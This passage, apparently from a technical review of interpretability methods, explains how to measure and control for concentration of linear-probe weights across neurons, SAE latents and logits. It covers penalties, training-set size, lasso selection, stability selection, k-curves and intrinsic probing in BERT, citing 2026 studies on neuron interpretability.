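The same probe therefore has the weights W_decᵀv on the latents, where each weight is the dot product of v with one latent's decoder direction. If v is unrelated to the decoder directions, and these have equal lengths and cover the space fairly evenly, the weights are roughly Gaussian and the share carried by the largest is again about 28%. A high share would be evidence that the residual-stream direction itself lines up with a few latents. A probe trained directly on the latents gives weaker evidence of this, because it can use the SAE's thresholds and have weights that match no direction in the residual stream. Another useful control is an SAE trained on a language model with random weights, since any concentration there can't reflect what the model learned.

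Logits have the clearest labels, because each coordinate corresponds to one vocabulary item. Their axes are privileged too, because rotating the logits would change the model's predictions. Adding the same number to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, but a probe can still use the average logit. If it does, part of its weight lies along a direction that doesn't affect the model's predictions.

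The logits of a large language model are also highly redundant. There can be more than 100,000 of them, but they all come from one residual-stream vector h with a few thousand dimensions. Apart from a possible constant, the logit of token t is u_t·h, where u_t is that token's row in the last matrix. Ridge weights are always a weighted sum of the centred training vectors, so the probe's weight on token t must be u_t·q, where q is the same vector for every token. Tokens with similar rows, such as capitalised and lower-case forms of a French word, therefore get similar weights. This spreads the squared weight over many variants of a word, even if the model treats them almost as one item.

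### The 2026 dispute over neurons

In 2026, researchers openly disagreed about whether neurons are a good coordinate system. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits, small sets of units that account for a model's behaviour on a task. Their main task was subject-verb agreement. For example, after "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has". To score each unit in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, they measured how much its activation changed when the subject switched between singular and plural, then multiplied that change by an estimate of how strongly the unit affects the difference between the two verbs' logits. They kept the highest-scoring units and set every other unit to its average activation.

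About 200 neurons, counting a neuron separately at each token position, were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost perfectly, and removing them nearly eliminated it. Circuits of neurons were about as small as circuits of SAE latents with the best scoring method, but somewhat larger with an older one. Neurons may therefore have looked worse in earlier comparisons because of the scoring method rather than the choice of coordinates.

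Their comparison of the MLP's neurons with its outputs also bears on the rotation argument. Circuits made of outputs needed about 100 times as many units as circuits made of neurons. A single matrix maps the neurons to the outputs, which lie in the residual stream's coordinates, where no axes are special by design. The result shows how strongly sparsity can depend on the axes, although the matrix isn't a rotation, because it also reduces the number of dimensions. Rotating the units would redistribute the scores among the coordinates, as it does with probe weights, but wouldn't change their sum, at least when each score is a change times a gradient. The neurons' scores also had a wider spread and more extreme values than those of the other kinds of unit.

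In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues more broadly that the field misread the classic examples of superposition and that neurons are mostly interpretable as they are. The essay counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as two "poles". In preliminary audits of the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main function, some 7% had two related functions, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as one function.

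In the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (November 2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations on each token raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Even in a random direction, the strongest 7.8% of coordinates hold about 38% of the squared length, so the test would need to be repeated in rotated coordinates to show how much of this robustness is due to the neurons. The researchers also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Using these, another model could distinguish passages where a neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy.

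The reply came on 28 November from inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. It reversed the test by fixing the rise in loss at 2.9% and measuring how many neurons a model must keep on each token to stay within it. The 23 open models had between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. In all four families of ordinary (dense) models, the required share of neurons fell as the models grew, but the required number rose:

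| Family | Sizes compared | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the number of neurons grew 36-fold. Whether larger models are "sparser" therefore depends on whether you count neurons or take a percentage. Similarly, a participation ratio can rise while the ratio divided by d falls.

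According to the reply, the Goodfire figure also may not generalise widely. Tigges and colleagues left one expert, which processes every token, untouched. Including its neurons raises the share of active neurons the model keeps from 7.8% to about 18%, or 12% if all of them are ranked together. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. Grouping the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm produced nearly the same selectivity. It is not yet known whether this applies to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

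None of these results comes from probe weights. Arora and colleagues measured effects on one behaviour, Cammarata estimated how many functions a neuron has, and the two November studies of sparsity counted all the neurons a model needs to process a token. A model could need 286,000 neurons for a token and still have a single neuron that identifies French. A neuron with one clear function may also be one of hundreds with that function. The most direct evidence that neurons are useful axes for a concept comes from the circuits, though only for a few tasks. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, add that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. These findings are good reasons to train probes on neurons, but the concentration of the resulting weights still has to be measured.

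### A protocol for comparing layers and representations

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a concept is more concentrated in layer 20 than in layer 10, or in SAE latents than in neurons. The raw shares could differ because of scale, dead coordinates, vector length or probe quality. The following procedure removes or measures these influences:

1. Use the same labelled examples, the same split into training and test data and the same way of averaging over tokens for every representation.
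2. Drop the coordinates that don't vary in the training data, and report how many there were. Set a minimum number of active examples for rarely active latents, because dividing by a tiny standard deviation turns a single activation into an enormous value.
3. Standardise the remaining coordinates, using means and standard deviations from the training data alone.
4. Train the probes and compare them at similar accuracy on held-out data. If one is much better, weaken it, for instance by giving it fewer examples, and report how its share changes.
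5. Compute each share next to a Gaussian baseline with the same number of weights and the same rounding rule.
6. Apply the random-rotation control to the activations from step 2, and repeat steps 3 to 5.
7. Shuffle the labels and refit the probe on the original coordinates.

The order of steps 2 and 6 matters. A random rotation mixes live coordinates into dead ones, so none are dead afterwards. Unless the dead coordinates are dropped before the rotation, they alone can make the share higher in the original coordinates than in the rotated ones.

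Matching the probes' accuracy matters because an inaccurate probe's weights are largely sampling noise. In standardised, weakly correlated coordinates, that noise is spread fairly evenly, so it can hide a few informative coordinates. A probe's weights might therefore be less concentrated in layer 10 only because the concept is harder to decode there. If the probes can't be matched in accuracy, the shares carried by their largest weights aren't directly comparable.

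A full rotation matrix takes a lot of memory and compute when a representation has tens of thousands of coordinates or more. The matrix has about 17 million entries for 4,096 coordinates, but more than 16 billion for 128,000 logits. For representations this large, one can standardise once, skip the rotation and use the Gaussian baseline, which is exact for rotations applied after standardising. This shortcut doesn't show what share the full procedure would give in arbitrary coordinates, where the baseline can be as high as 51%.

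Representations should be compared by how far the share carried by the largest weights exceeds its value under each control. Suppose the share for SAE latents is 45%, compared with 30% after rotation and 43% with shuffled labels. Suppose also that the share for neurons is 38%, compared with 29% after rotation and 30% with shuffled labels. The latents have the higher share, but it exceeds the shuffled-label control by only two points, compared with eight for the neurons, so less of it depends on the concept.

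## How training-set size and the penalty change the weights

Two researchers who probe the same layer of a model for the same concept can get very different top-5% shares if one has 50 labelled passages and the other has 5,000, or if they set the penalty differently. Because the model is the same, this difference is not evidence of how it encodes the concept.

### What a few examples can determine

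The formula for ridge weights has an equivalent form that is easier to interpret when examples are scarce:

w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹y.

Multiplying Xᵀ by a list of N numbers gives a weighted sum of the centred training vectors:

w = α₁x₁ + … + α_N x_N.

The labels affect the coefficients α₁ to α_N, but the weights are always a linear combination of the training activations. With eight examples, the 4,096 weights of an SAE probe combine at most eight vectors. Centring makes these vectors add up to zero, so at most seven are linearly independent.

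When a probe is trained on only one French passage and one English passage, its weights are proportional to the difference between the two activation vectors. If the French passage is also the only one about fishing, a probe for fishing gets exactly the same weights. With four positive and four negative examples, there are 70 ways to assign the labels. Swapping the positive and negative labels only flips the sign of the weights, so at a given penalty, the share carried by the largest weights has one of the same 35 values for every concept that splits those eight passages evenly. A researcher can compute all 35 as an exact version of the shuffled-label control.

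Small training sets also leave more latents inactive, and their zero weights raise the share. Suppose that each SAE latent fires on a random 1% of passages, and that the latents that have fired at least once get Gaussian weights:

| Training passages | Latents that never fire | Top-5% share |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 92% | 98% |
| 24 | 79% | 70% |
| 96 | 38% | 38% |
| 384 | 2% | 28% |

The share falls from 98% to 28% only because more latents become active as passages are added. Real latents fire at very different rates, which would make the fall more gradual. The four training sizes come from the protein study, for which Tsui and colleagues published only average shares.

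### Strong and weak penalties

Let C be the covariance matrix of the training activations and c the list of covariances between each coordinate and the label. Dividing by N turns the ridge formula into

w = (C + (λ/N)I)⁻¹c.

The effect of the penalty therefore depends on λ/N, so a fixed λ becomes weaker as the training set grows.

When λ/N is much larger than the variance of the activations in any direction, C has little effect on the weights, and w is approximately (N/λ)c. For a yes-or-no concept, c is proportional to the difference between the class means, so the weights are approximately proportional to it too.

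With plenty of data and a weak penalty, the weights approach C⁻¹c, which also cancels noise that several coordinates share. In the earlier example, x₁ was the signal plus noise of variance 4, and x₂ was the noise alone. Without a penalty, x₁ has 50% of the squared weight. Its share rises to 61% when λ/N is 1, 92% when λ/N is 10, and close to 100% when the penalty is very strong. Changing only the penalty can therefore make the same signal look shared between two coordinates or confined to one.

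Probes that detect false statements made by language models show how much the two limits can differ in practice. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) compares such probes on three models of about 7 billion parameters and three datasets. The metric is AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. The difference between class means reached 0.834 on average, and logistic regression with a squared penalty reached 0.952. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which multiplies the mean difference by an inverse covariance matrix, reached 0.920 with the matrix shrunk towards a simpler one for stability.

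Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026) measured how much data the inverse covariance matrix needs in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*. They added "True" or "False" after each answer from a model and trained probes to predict whether that word was right. For Llama 3.2 3B, whose activations have 3,072 dimensions, the covariance matrix has 4.7 million free parameters. Even if the true variance were 1 in every direction, variance estimates from 20,000 examples would range from 0.37 to 1.94. Taking the inverse gives too much weight to directions whose variance is underestimated. With 1.22 million examples, the range narrows to 0.90–1.10.

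In Qwen2.5 3B, the larger training set raised the AUROC of LDA on new questions from 0.599 to 0.632, so the smaller set's nearly ten examples per coordinate had been too few for the weights to stabilize. Shrinking the covariance matrix made almost no further difference, but ignoring correlations altogether lowered validation AUROC from 0.61–0.77 to 0.52–0.65 across the three models. The correlations therefore contain useful information, but a probe needs a lot of data to use it.

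### Estimation noise

The fitted weights can be split into a systematic part, which would be the same for every training sample, and noise from the particular examples drawn. Call the sums of squares of these parts S and E. If the systematic part lies in far fewer than 5% of the coordinates and the noise is Gaussian, the top 5% of weights contain all of S and about 28% of E:

top-5% share ≈ (S + 0.28E)/(S + E).

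If the systematic weights are dense and Gaussian, adding Gaussian noise gives another Gaussian vector, so the share stays near 28% however large the training set is.

Suppose a probe has 1,000 standardised, uncorrelated input coordinates. Ten of them each account for 5% of the variance in the label, and the rest are uninformative. With a strong penalty, the weights are proportional to the coordinates' estimated covariances with the label, and each estimate has a sampling variance of about 1/N. On that scale, S is 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 and E is 1,000/N.

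| Training examples | Noise-to-signal ratio E/S | Share, ten informative coordinates | Share, dense Gaussian weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4 | 42% | 28% |
| 2,000 | 1 | 64% | 28% |
| 8,000 | 1/4 | 86% | 28% |

The share doubles even though the encoding doesn't change. A researcher with 500 examples would measure a share of 42%, the same as for smoothly distributed Laplace weights, and could easily miss that ten coordinates carry the whole signal. The formula overestimates the share when the signal occupies close to 5% of the coordinates, because the signal weights then leave few places in the top 5% for large noise weights.

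Without a penalty, the share carried by the largest weights can fall before it rises as the training set grows. When there are about as many examples as coordinates, a probe has to use large, erratic weights to fit the labels. In the same example with Gaussian activations, the share would be about 40% for 500 examples, 34% for 1,100 and 64% for 2,000.

In a concentrated probe on SAE latents, adding training examples reduces noise, which raises the largest weights' share, but also introduces newly active latents, which lower it. A share that stays flat from 24 to 384 examples could therefore be the result of two large changes that cancel out.

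The total number of examples can also be a poor guide to the noise. If both classes have the same variance, the sampling variance of the difference between their means is proportional to 1/n₁ + 1/n₀, where n₁ and n₀ are the class sizes. Five positive and 1,750 negative examples therefore estimate that difference about as precisely as ten of each. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained spam probes on data this unbalanced. With one to ten spam emails, using 1,750 legitimate emails instead of an equal number raised AUROC by an average of 0.045 across the five best kinds of probe. With 50 to 150 spam emails, the average gain was zero.

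### Penalties that create zeros

Ridge and lasso treat small weights differently. For standardised, uncorrelated coordinates, the ridge formula given earlier reduces to

w_j = c_j / (1 + λ/N),

which shrinks every weight by the same factor. The lasso weight is

w_j = sign(c_j) · max(|c_j| − λ/(2N), 0).

Lasso subtracts the same amount from the magnitude of every weight and sets a weight to zero if nothing is left. An elastic net subtracts in the same way and then divides what is left, so it also produces zeros.

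Lasso's subtraction concentrates the weights even when there is no signal. If the covariances are pure Gaussian noise and lasso keeps the largest 20% of them, the top-5% share is 78%. If it keeps 5% or fewer, the share is 100%. A lasso probe therefore can't be compared with the 28% baseline and needs a baseline from shuffled labels at the same penalty. The threshold λ/(2N) falls as the training-set size N grows, so with a fixed λ more coordinates get non-zero weights, however the concept is encoded.

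Tyagi and Heimersheim used an L1 penalty for their SAE probes because they assumed that only a few latents matter for a given concept. The zeros in such a probe are partly a result of the penalty, so they can't confirm that assumption. High accuracy doesn't confirm it either. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) normally used L1 for SAE latents and a squared penalty for raw activations in GPT-4o, but they saw no difference in performance when they varied the type of penalty.

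### When lasso finds the right coordinates

If the ideal probe has only a few non-zero weights, lasso can reliably identify those coordinates only when the irrelevant coordinates are not too strongly correlated with them. The precise requirement is the *irrepresentable condition*, which *Lasso-type recovery of sparse representations for high-dimensional data* (2008) discusses in detail. It applies to each irrelevant coordinate separately. When a linear regression predicts that coordinate from the relevant ones, each regression coefficient is multiplied by the sign of the corresponding coordinate's weight in the ideal probe, and the sum of these products must lie between −1 and 1.

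For example, suppose two relevant coordinates are uncorrelated with each other and have positive weights. If a third, irrelevant coordinate has a correlation of 0.4 with each, the sum is 0.8 and lasso can leave it out. If the correlations are 0.6, the sum is 1.2, and lasso will not reliably find the right set even with unlimited data, because the third coordinate is so similar to the other two combined that using it reduces the penalty. If the two relevant weights had opposite signs, the sum would be zero and the condition would hold.

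With thousands of correlated activations, at least one irrelevant coordinate is likely to violate the condition. *A Selective Overview of Variable Selection in High Dimensional Feature Space* (2009) gives this as the reason lasso tends to select many false positives. *Least angle and ℓ1 penalized regression* (2008) reports that the best penalty for prediction is weaker than the best penalty for selecting the relevant coordinates, so a probe tuned for accuracy usually keeps some noise coordinates as well.

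The weights can be nearly right even when some of the selected coordinates are wrong. *Lasso-type recovery* proves that even if the irrepresentable condition fails, the weight vector as a whole approaches the true one under weaker conditions as the training set grows. The irrelevant coordinates then have small weights that add little to the sum of squares, so the top-5% share may be accurate even if many of them are selected.

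### Stability selection

*Stability Selection* (2008) introduced a way to check a list of selected coordinates by repeating the selection on different parts of the data. *High-dimensional regression in practice* (2018) describes the version that uses lasso:

1. Draw many random subsamples of the training examples without replacement, usually half of the examples each time.
2. Fit a lasso probe to each subsample at several penalties.
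3. For each penalty, record how often each coordinate gets a non-zero weight.
4. Keep the coordinates whose frequency exceeds a cutoff, such as 90%, at any of the penalties.

The method limits the expected number of false selections to

q² / ((2π − 1)d),

where q is the average number of coordinates selected per subsample across all the penalties, π is the cutoff and d is the number of coordinates. With 4,000 coordinates, a cutoff of 90% and 50 selections per subsample, the limit is about 0.8 false selections. With 800 selections per subsample, it is 200, which is too many to be useful, so the penalties must be strong.

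This limit assumes that all irrelevant coordinates are equally likely to be selected, which is doubtful for activations. *Variable selection with error control* (2011) does not need to define which coordinates are relevant. It draws the subsamples in pairs, with no example in both, and limits how many of the selected coordinates are ones that a single lasso fit would rarely choose.

Redundancy can make stability selection miss a real signal. If ten nearly identical features carry the concept and lasso selects one of them at random in each subsample, each feature is selected in about 10% of subsamples and none reaches the cutoff. Researchers who have identified the groups of correlated features can solve this by counting how often lasso selects at least one member of a group.

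### How stable probe weights are in practice

Lee and colleagues ranked residual-stream coordinates by the size of their L1 weights in five-fold cross-validation. Only four of the top 20 coordinates were the same in all five folds, although any two of the training sets share three-quarters of their examples. Five random lists of 20 from about 4,000 coordinates would almost never share even one, so the rankings contain some information. They conclude that no fixed set of coordinates carries the signal, but the low overlap is weak evidence for a distributed encoding, because the top 20 would also be unstable if the weights were noisy or if lasso chose between nearly identical coordinates.

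Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, trained ten toxicity probes on one layer of Gemma 3 1B, using a different set of 500 examples for each, and compared their whole weight vectors. All ten probes used standardised activations and logistic regression with a squared penalty. The average cosine similarity between the weight vectors was 0.25, and individual pairs ranged from about 0.17 to 0.33. Random directions in a space with more than a thousand dimensions would rarely have a similarity above 0.1, so the probes had something in common.

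Under the noise model, two probes with the same systematic weights and independent noise have an expected cosine similarity of about S/(S + E). A similarity of 0.25 therefore means that three-quarters of the squared weight is noise. Even if the systematic part lay entirely in a few coordinates, each probe's top-5% share would be only about 46%. Averaging the ten weight vectors would cut E by a factor of ten and raise the systematic part to about 77% of the squared weight. This treats the average probe at 500 examples as the signal, but a larger training set could also change that average by weakening the penalty.

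Wehner and Fritz suggest that the similarity may be low because each sample covers different aspects of toxicity and because many different directions in a high-dimensional space classify almost equally well. These causes are more plausible than different local minima, which they also list, because logistic regression with a squared penalty has only one minimum.

Probes with dissimilar weights can therefore still make similar predictions. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compares two probes with a cosine similarity that takes the covariance of the activations into account:

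w_AᵀCw_B / √(w_AᵀCw_A · w_BᵀCw_B).

The covariance-weighted cosine similarity between two probes is the correlation between their scores. In one paper's data, the activations have 8,192 dimensions but vary substantially along fewer than 100 directions. Along the other directions, noise in the weights hardly affects the scores but lowers the ordinary cosine similarity. The weighted similarity explained 98% of the variation in how well truth probes worked on other types of statement, compared with 56% for the ordinary similarity. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) repeated the comparison on 24 datasets, including gender classification and general language tasks. The weighted similarity explained more than 93% of the variation in every condition, while the ordinary similarity explained as little as 6% in one.

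Like the ordinary cosine similarity, the top-5% share counts in full the noise in directions that barely affect the predictions. If two probes have a weighted similarity near 1 and an ordinary similarity near 0.25, the data determine the predictions well but leave most of the individual weights uncertain.

Steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, can also differ in direction and still perform about equally well overall. Braun (2026) found this in Llama 2 7B Chat by training vectors for the same behaviour with different types of prompt. The study, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, used seven prompt types and 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Because the prompts differed, more training data alone might not make the vectors' directions more similar.

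### Measuring the share at different training sizes

No published study appears to plot the top-5% share of probe weights against the number of training examples. The learning curves of Tyagi and Heimersheim and of Tillman and Mossing show accuracy, which can level off while the weights are still changing. A researcher can measure the missing curve as follows:

1. Choose training sizes that double each time, such as 50, 100, 200 and so on, with the same balance of classes at every size.
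2. Draw at least 20 random subsamples of each size and fit a probe to each one. Subsamples close to the size of the full dataset overlap heavily, so the spread of their results understates the uncertainty.
3. Run the analysis once with λ/N fixed and once with λ tuned on validation data, to separate the effect of more data from that of a changing penalty.
4. Plot the average share and its spread against N, both for all coordinates and for those that vary in the subsample.
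5. Add a curve for shuffled labels, using the penalties chosen for the real labels. Tuning the penalty again on shuffled labels would usually make it much stronger, which changes the weights for a different reason.
6. At each size, compute both kinds of cosine similarity between probes trained on subsamples with no examples in common.

The two curves are most informative together:

| Share with real labels | Share with shuffled labels | Likely explanation |
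|---|---|---|
| Rises with N | Stays near its baseline | A few large weights emerge as noise falls |
| Falls with N | Falls in the same way | More coordinates become active |
| High at every N | Equally high | The inputs or the penalty cause the concentration |
| Near the baseline at every N | Near the baseline at every N | Dense weights, or too much noise to tell |

The similarity between probes helps with the last case. If it is close to 1, the weights are stable and dense in these coordinates. If it is close to 0, the true weights could be highly concentrated even if the learned weights don't show it.

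Splitting the data into three parts and training a separate probe on each can reduce the effect of noise on the share. The first probe serves only to choose the top 5% of coordinates. Multiplying each coordinate's weight in the second probe by its weight in the third gives a product that equals the squared systematic weight on average, because the noise in the two probes is independent. The sum of these products over the chosen coordinates, divided by the sum over all coordinates, estimates how much of the systematic part the chosen coordinates hold.

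In the example with ten informative coordinates and 500 examples per part, this estimate would be close to 100%, against an ordinary share of 42%. For dense Gaussian weights with the same amount of noise, it would be about 10%, because the coordinates selected using the first probe are often the wrong ones. It would rise towards 28% with more data. A single split gives a noisy estimate, so it is best to sum the products over many random splits before dividing.

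## How few dimensions a probe needs

The most direct way to test whether a few coordinates are enough to predict a concept is to train a probe on only k coordinates, measure its performance on held-out data, and repeat this for larger k. The plot of performance against k, or k-curve, rises steeply and levels off early if a few coordinates hold most of the information the full probe can extract.

The k-curve can show that a probe needs very few coordinates even when its weights are spread evenly over many. Suppose each of 100 coordinates equals the same signal s, with variance 1, plus its own independent noise with variance 0.01. The coordinates are statistically interchangeable, so ridge regression gives them all the same weight, and the top-5% share is 5%, the lowest possible. The full probe's score has a correlation of 0.99995 with s, and a probe that reads just one coordinate still reaches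 0.995.

This works only if the smaller probe gets new weights. Each weight in the full probe is about 0.01, so deleting 99 of them would leave a score about a hundredth of the right size. With the old threshold, the classifier would then put nearly every passage in the same class.

Concentrated weights don't guarantee a steep k-curve either. If the coordinates are standardised and uncorrelated, and data are plentiful, the k-curve is the cumulative curve of the squared weights, because the share of squared weight on the best k coordinates equals the fraction of the full probe's explained variance that they can account for. In the earlier example with ten weights of 3 and 990 of 0.3, the largest 50 weights have 52% of the squared weight, so a probe on those 50 coordinates explains about half as much variance as the full probe. With correlated coordinates, the two curves can differ as much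 as they do for the 100 near-copies.

Refitting also corrects for differences in scale, as long as the penalty is light. Redundant coordinates no longer distort the result, because a second copy of a signal adds nothing to performance. In the earlier example, one coordinate equal to t held most of the squared weight and ten copies of s shared the rest. The best single coordinate explains half of the variance in s + t, and the best pair explains all of it. But finding the best pair requires a selection method that scale and redundancy don't distort.

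### Choosing the coordinates

One MLP layer of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model has 16,384 neurons, which form 134 million pairs and 733 billion triples. Testing every set quickly becomes impossible as the sets get larger, so Gurnee and colleagues compared several faster ways to choose a set of k neurons. To save time, they first narrowed each layer to at most 1,024 neurons, keeping those whose average activation differed most between the two classes. After each method picked its k neurons, they trained a new logistic regression on them.

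*Mean difference* gives each coordinate the score

s_j = |average of x_j over positive examples − average of x_j over negative examples|

and keeps the k highest. This is fast, but the score depends on the coordinate's scale. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) therefore divides each unit's activations by their average non-zero size before comparing the classes. Mean difference also ignores redundancy. If s varies slightly more than t in the example above, the ten copies of s take the first ten places, and the k-curve stays near 50% until k reaches 11. A coordinate that only cancels noise has the same average in both classes, so this method ranks it last, even if adding it would make the probe perfect. The *F-statistic*, which divides the variation between classes by the variation within them, corrects for scale but has the other two problems.

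*Mutual information* measures how much a coordinate's activation reduces uncertainty about the label:

I = H(label) − H(label | x_j),

where H is entropy. It can pick up relationships that a linear probe can't use. If a neuron's activation is +2 or −2, equally often, on French passages and 0 on all others, it reveals the label completely, but a single threshold gets at most 75% of a balanced dataset right. Gurnee and colleagues estimated mutual information from the distances between neighbouring activation values. For SAE latents, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the mutual information between the label and whether the latent fires.

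*L1 magnitude* trains one probe on all the candidates with an L1 penalty and keeps the k largest weights. Because training fits all the weights together, the probe tends not to give large weights to several candidates that carry the same signal.

*Adaptive thresholding* removes coordinates in stages:

1. Train a probe on many coordinates with an elastic-net penalty.
2. Keep the coordinates with the largest weights.
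3. Retrain the probe on those alone.
4. Repeat with a smaller number each time.

Retraining matters because two nearly identical dimensions may each have a modest weight at first. After one is removed, retraining can shift its weight to the other, which may then be large enough to be kept in the next round.

*Exact optimisation* finds the set of k coordinates with the lowest training loss and proves that no other set does better. Gurnee and colleagues used a support vector machine, another kind of linear classifier, with a limit on the number of non-zero weights. A cutting-plane algorithm tightens a bound on the lowest possible loss until the best set found so far reaches it. This was practical for only 50 candidate neurons, so any guarantee covers only those neurons, and the search often hit its one-minute time limit at larger k.

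The next table gives the F1 scores of five of these methods and of randomly chosen neurons, averaged over all models and features, using the best layer for each. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where the precision P is the fraction of the probe's positive predictions that are correct and the recall R is the fraction of positive examples that it classifies as positive.

| Selection method | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 | Seconds |
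|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.629 | 0.690 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.857 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| F-statistic | 0.832 | 0.856 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.851 | 0.869 | 0.886 | 32 |
| L1 magnitude | 0.818 | 0.853 | 0.882 | 0.906 | 8 |
| Exact optimisation | 0.831 | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.902 | 53 |

The simplest method does almost as well as the one that takes the most compute. L1 magnitude is the worst of the five methods at k = 1 and the best at k = 8, probably because mean difference starts to select redundant neurons.

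The first row matters more than the differences between the others. Eight random neurons reach 0.755, which shows that much of the information is widely available. Accuracy can rise steeply with k even if every coordinate carries the concept equally. Suppose each of 100 coordinates has class averages one standard deviation apart and independent Gaussian noise. A probe on any k of them has accuracy Φ(√k/2), where Φ is the cumulative Gaussian distribution. This gives 69% for one coordinate, 84% for four and 98% for sixteen. Accuracy barely rises after that, but any other sixteen coordinates would do just as well. A good result at small k is evidence of localised encoding only if the selected coordinates clearly beat random ones.

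The selection must also use only training data. Among 10,000 coordinates of noise, the best will have a correlation of about 0.5 with the labels of 50 examples by chance. If those 50 include the test examples, the probe will appear to work. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* tunes the penalty by five-fold cross-validation and avoids this problem by repeating both the selection and the standardisation within each training fold.

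### Grammar in BERT and fastText

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues selected dimensions greedily, one at a time. To choose 50 of BERT's 768 dimensions, this procedure has to test 768 + 767 + … + 719 = 37,175 sets. Training a separate probe for each would take far too long, so they designed a probe that needs training only once:

1. For each value v of a grammatical attribute, such as singular or plural, estimate the mean μ_v and the covariance matrix Σ_v of the activation vectors of words with that value. Treat these vectors as draws from a Gaussian distribution.
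2. For a set C of dimensions, keep only the entries of μ_v and the rows and columns of Σ_v that belong to C. These describe the Gaussian distribution of the shorter vectors exactly, so no retraining is necessary.
3. Compute the probability of each value from Bayes' rule: p(v | h_C) is proportional to p(v) times the Gaussian density of the shortened vector h_C.
4. Add the dimension that most raises the probability of the correct values in a validation set, and continue until there are 50.

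This *decomposable* probe isn't linear, because each value has its own covariance matrix. A dimension can therefore help if it varies more for plural words than for singular ones, even if the averages are equal. A linear probe might need more dimensions to do as well.

They applied the method to 36 languages, using the last layer of multilingual BERT and fastText, an older system that gives each word the same vector in every context. On average, the curves levelled off at about 35 dimensions for BERT and 10 for fastText. Normalised mutual information is 1 if the probe removes all uncertainty about the attribute and 0 if it does no better than the overall frequencies of the values. With two dimensions, fastText scored 0.306, about twice BERT's score. By 50 dimensions, the gap had shrunk to 0.053. In the Indic languages, however, BERT was ahead at two dimensions.

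Accuracy would have been a poor measure here. For Latin, the probe was right slightly more than 65% of the time, but always guessing the most common value would have been right 65% of the time, and the mutual information was close to zero.

The figure of 35 probably understates how many dimensions hold useful information. BERT's activations are not exactly Gaussian, and the estimated mutual information eventually fell as the probe read more dimensions. The published curves show the best value reached so far, so they flatten where the estimate started to fall. A curve can therefore level off because the Gaussian model stops working, even if the remaining dimensions are informative.

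Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing*, replaced the Gaussian model with a linear probe that learns to work with missing dimensions. At each training step, the method draws random subsets of dimensions, sets the others to zero and adjusts the weights to predict well from the dimensions that remain. It also learns which subsets to draw. The *Poisson* version includes each dimension independently, with its own learned probability. The *conditional Poisson* version first picks the subset's size at random, so small subsets come up as often as large ones. The ordinary linear probe of Dalvi and colleagues corresponds to drawing the full set every time.

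The researchers tested the probes on 29 combinations of language and attribute, drawing 100 random subsets of each size. The table shows the average normalised mutual information. For six of the combinations they also retrained a probe from scratch on every subset.

| Probe | 10 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 | All 768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear probe, 29 combinations | −0.28 | −0.18 | −0.06 | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
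| Conditional Poisson, 29 combinations | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Conditional Poisson, 6 combinations | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Retrained each time, 6 combinations | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

The negative values in the first row mean that the ordinary probe, cut down without retraining, predicts worse than the overall label frequencies would. An analyst who deleted its smaller weights could conclude that the concept needs hundreds of dimensions. The latent-variable probe avoids most of this loss, but with 50 dimensions it still reaches only 0.21, compared with 0.36 for a retrained probe, because it uses one set of weights for every subset.

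In the last row, a random third of BERT's dimensions gives 0.70, compared with 0.81 for all of them, so grammatical information in BERT is highly redundant. Fifty random dimensions give less than half of the full value, so the choice of dimensions matters for a small probe.

The conditional Poisson probe performed about as well as the Gaussian probe when both used only a few greedily chosen dimensions, and far better when both used many. Stańczak and colleagues also found flatter curves for grammatical gender in Russian and Polish than in Arabic and Portuguese. They suggest that gender information is more dispersed in Russian and Polish. But those two languages have three genders in this data, while Arabic and Portuguese have two, which makes the task harder however gender is encoded.

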